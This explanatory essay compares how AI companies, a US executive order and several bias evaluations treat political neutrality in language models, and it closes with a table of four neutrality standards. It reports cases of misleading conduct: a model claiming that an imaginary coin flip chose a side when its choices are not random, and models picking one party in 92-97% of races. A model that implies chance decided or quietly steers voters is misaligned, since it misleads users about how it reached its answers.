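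The Spec makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. The model should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and should avoid false neutrality where there is no moral ambiguity. OpenAI also wants its models to argue for almost any side on request. In its example, a user asks the model to explain why Stalin was a good leader, and an acceptable reply makes the case but mentions that his regime caused millions of deaths.

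These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to these rules. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in slanted political questions.

The Spec includes an example in which a user insists that the model pick a side. The model says it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes". A real coin would favour neither side over many conversations, but Jang and colleagues found that models are poor at imitating one. A model's imaginary coin could therefore land on the same side almost every time, while the model implied that chance had decided.

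Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. If a user asks directly, Claude may acknowledge that it has a view and politely decline to share it. This restraint applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic says it does not justify false balance.

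xAI puts more emphasis on seeking the truth than on neutrality. In instructions for Grok that it published in July 2025, the company told the model to consult sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective views from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A model following these instructions could reach a verdict on a politician, provided that it had evidence.

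The difference between the companies shows in their models' writing. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared the models with the Swedish parties. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, while Grok differed clearly from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

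None of the models consistently favoured one party, and most ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. This doesn't show that they avoided taking sides, because a model could end up there by staying neutral, by supporting centrist policies, or by agreeing with the left on some issues and the right on others.

### US federal purchasing rules

President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

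Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

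The order restricts judgements that a developer adds deliberately, so its wording does not clearly cover an unintended lean that comes from training data or annotators. It does not require models to match public opinion. Its main example of a dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", which is itself politically disputed. The rules apply to models the government buys, not to the chatbots that companies offer the public, although a company may prefer to supply the same model to both.

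### How the companies test for bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each written reply for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
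- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier ones. Bias was most common with charged prompts, and liberal ones affected the models more than conservative ones.

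OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies, including those about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation left out answers based on web searches, which are important for questions about current politicians.

A distributional model would do badly on OpenAI's test because every reply would present a political opinion as the model's own. This would be true even if the model matched the public by approving of a politician 55% of the time and disapproving 45% of the time. The test measures how well a model follows the company's chosen standard, so a good score is not evidence that the model reflects the spread of public views.

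A more recent OpenAI test of the whole Model Spec contains little about politics. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the document, fewer than three per part. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the spec on 87% of the prompts and GPT-4o on 72%.

Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposite sides, such as an essay defending a party's policy and an essay defending its opponents' policy. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful and engaged. The original version, from November 2025, had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and also measured refusals and how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs and Llama 4 on 66%.

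Because a Claude model did the grading, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts politely avoiding a request as fair treatment.

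The latest even-handedness score is 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic announced on October 14, 2026. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for this result. The site ran its own test of 36 pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge model from another company rated 34 to 36 of them as even-handed. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, so this test is too small to confirm or refute the 99%.

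Even-handedness in this sense is closest to steerable pluralism. A model could write equally good essays for and against a politician and still approve of that politician whenever someone asked for its own view.

### A survey, a voter and a speech

The table applies the four standards to one politician with 55% approval.

| Use | Distributional | Overton | Steerable | Reticent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
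| Simulating a survey | Approves in about 55 of 100 answers | Describes both camps, which isn't a survey answer | Answers as the described respondent | Produces no data |
| Answering a voter | Gives a random verdict | Explains the main arguments | Applies the voter's stated priorities | Gives facts without a recommendation |
| Arguing one side | May argue the wrong side | Argues both sides | Argues the requested side | May treat the request as one for its own opinion |

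A survey simulator should be distributional, and also steerable if the researcher wants results for particular groups. The main objections to distributional answers are weaker here because the researcher has already chosen a population, and because removing prejudiced answers would hide how common the prejudice is. Training a model not to take sides can make it worse at simulating surveys, so a simulator may need different training or instructions from a public chatbot. The researcher still has to check its results against real respondents, including the spread of views within each party.

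When a voter asks a question, combining Overton pluralism with reticence works better. The model can describe the candidates' records and the main arguments about them, state facts plainly, and leave the choice to the voter. If the voter says which issues matter most, the model can compare the candidates on those. It should explain the comparison so that the voter can check it and see how different priorities would change the result.

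Models can strongly favour one party when a user forbids a balanced answer. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

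The models did not simply follow local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. These counts are across different races, so they show a strong partisan lean but not how much a model's answer would vary if someone asked about the same race repeatedly.

OpenAI responded that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This difference matters for estimating the effect on voters, because the chatbots in the Princeton audit almost never recommended a candidate outright. But OpenAI intends the Model Spec to cover the developer interface too. A model that chose between parties by flipping a fair coin, as in the Spec's example, would almost never pick the same party in 97% of several hundred races.

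When a user asks for a speech praising or criticising a politician, the model should be steerable. The user knows the speech will be one-sided and would gain little from one that kept switching sides. The model should still avoid inventing facts, and a short note about serious abuses may be appropriate, as in OpenAI's Stalin example. A developer can test fairness by requesting speeches for and against the same politician, then asking supporters to judge the favourable speech and critics the unfavourable one. If only one group recognises its own arguments, the model is not representing both sides equally well.
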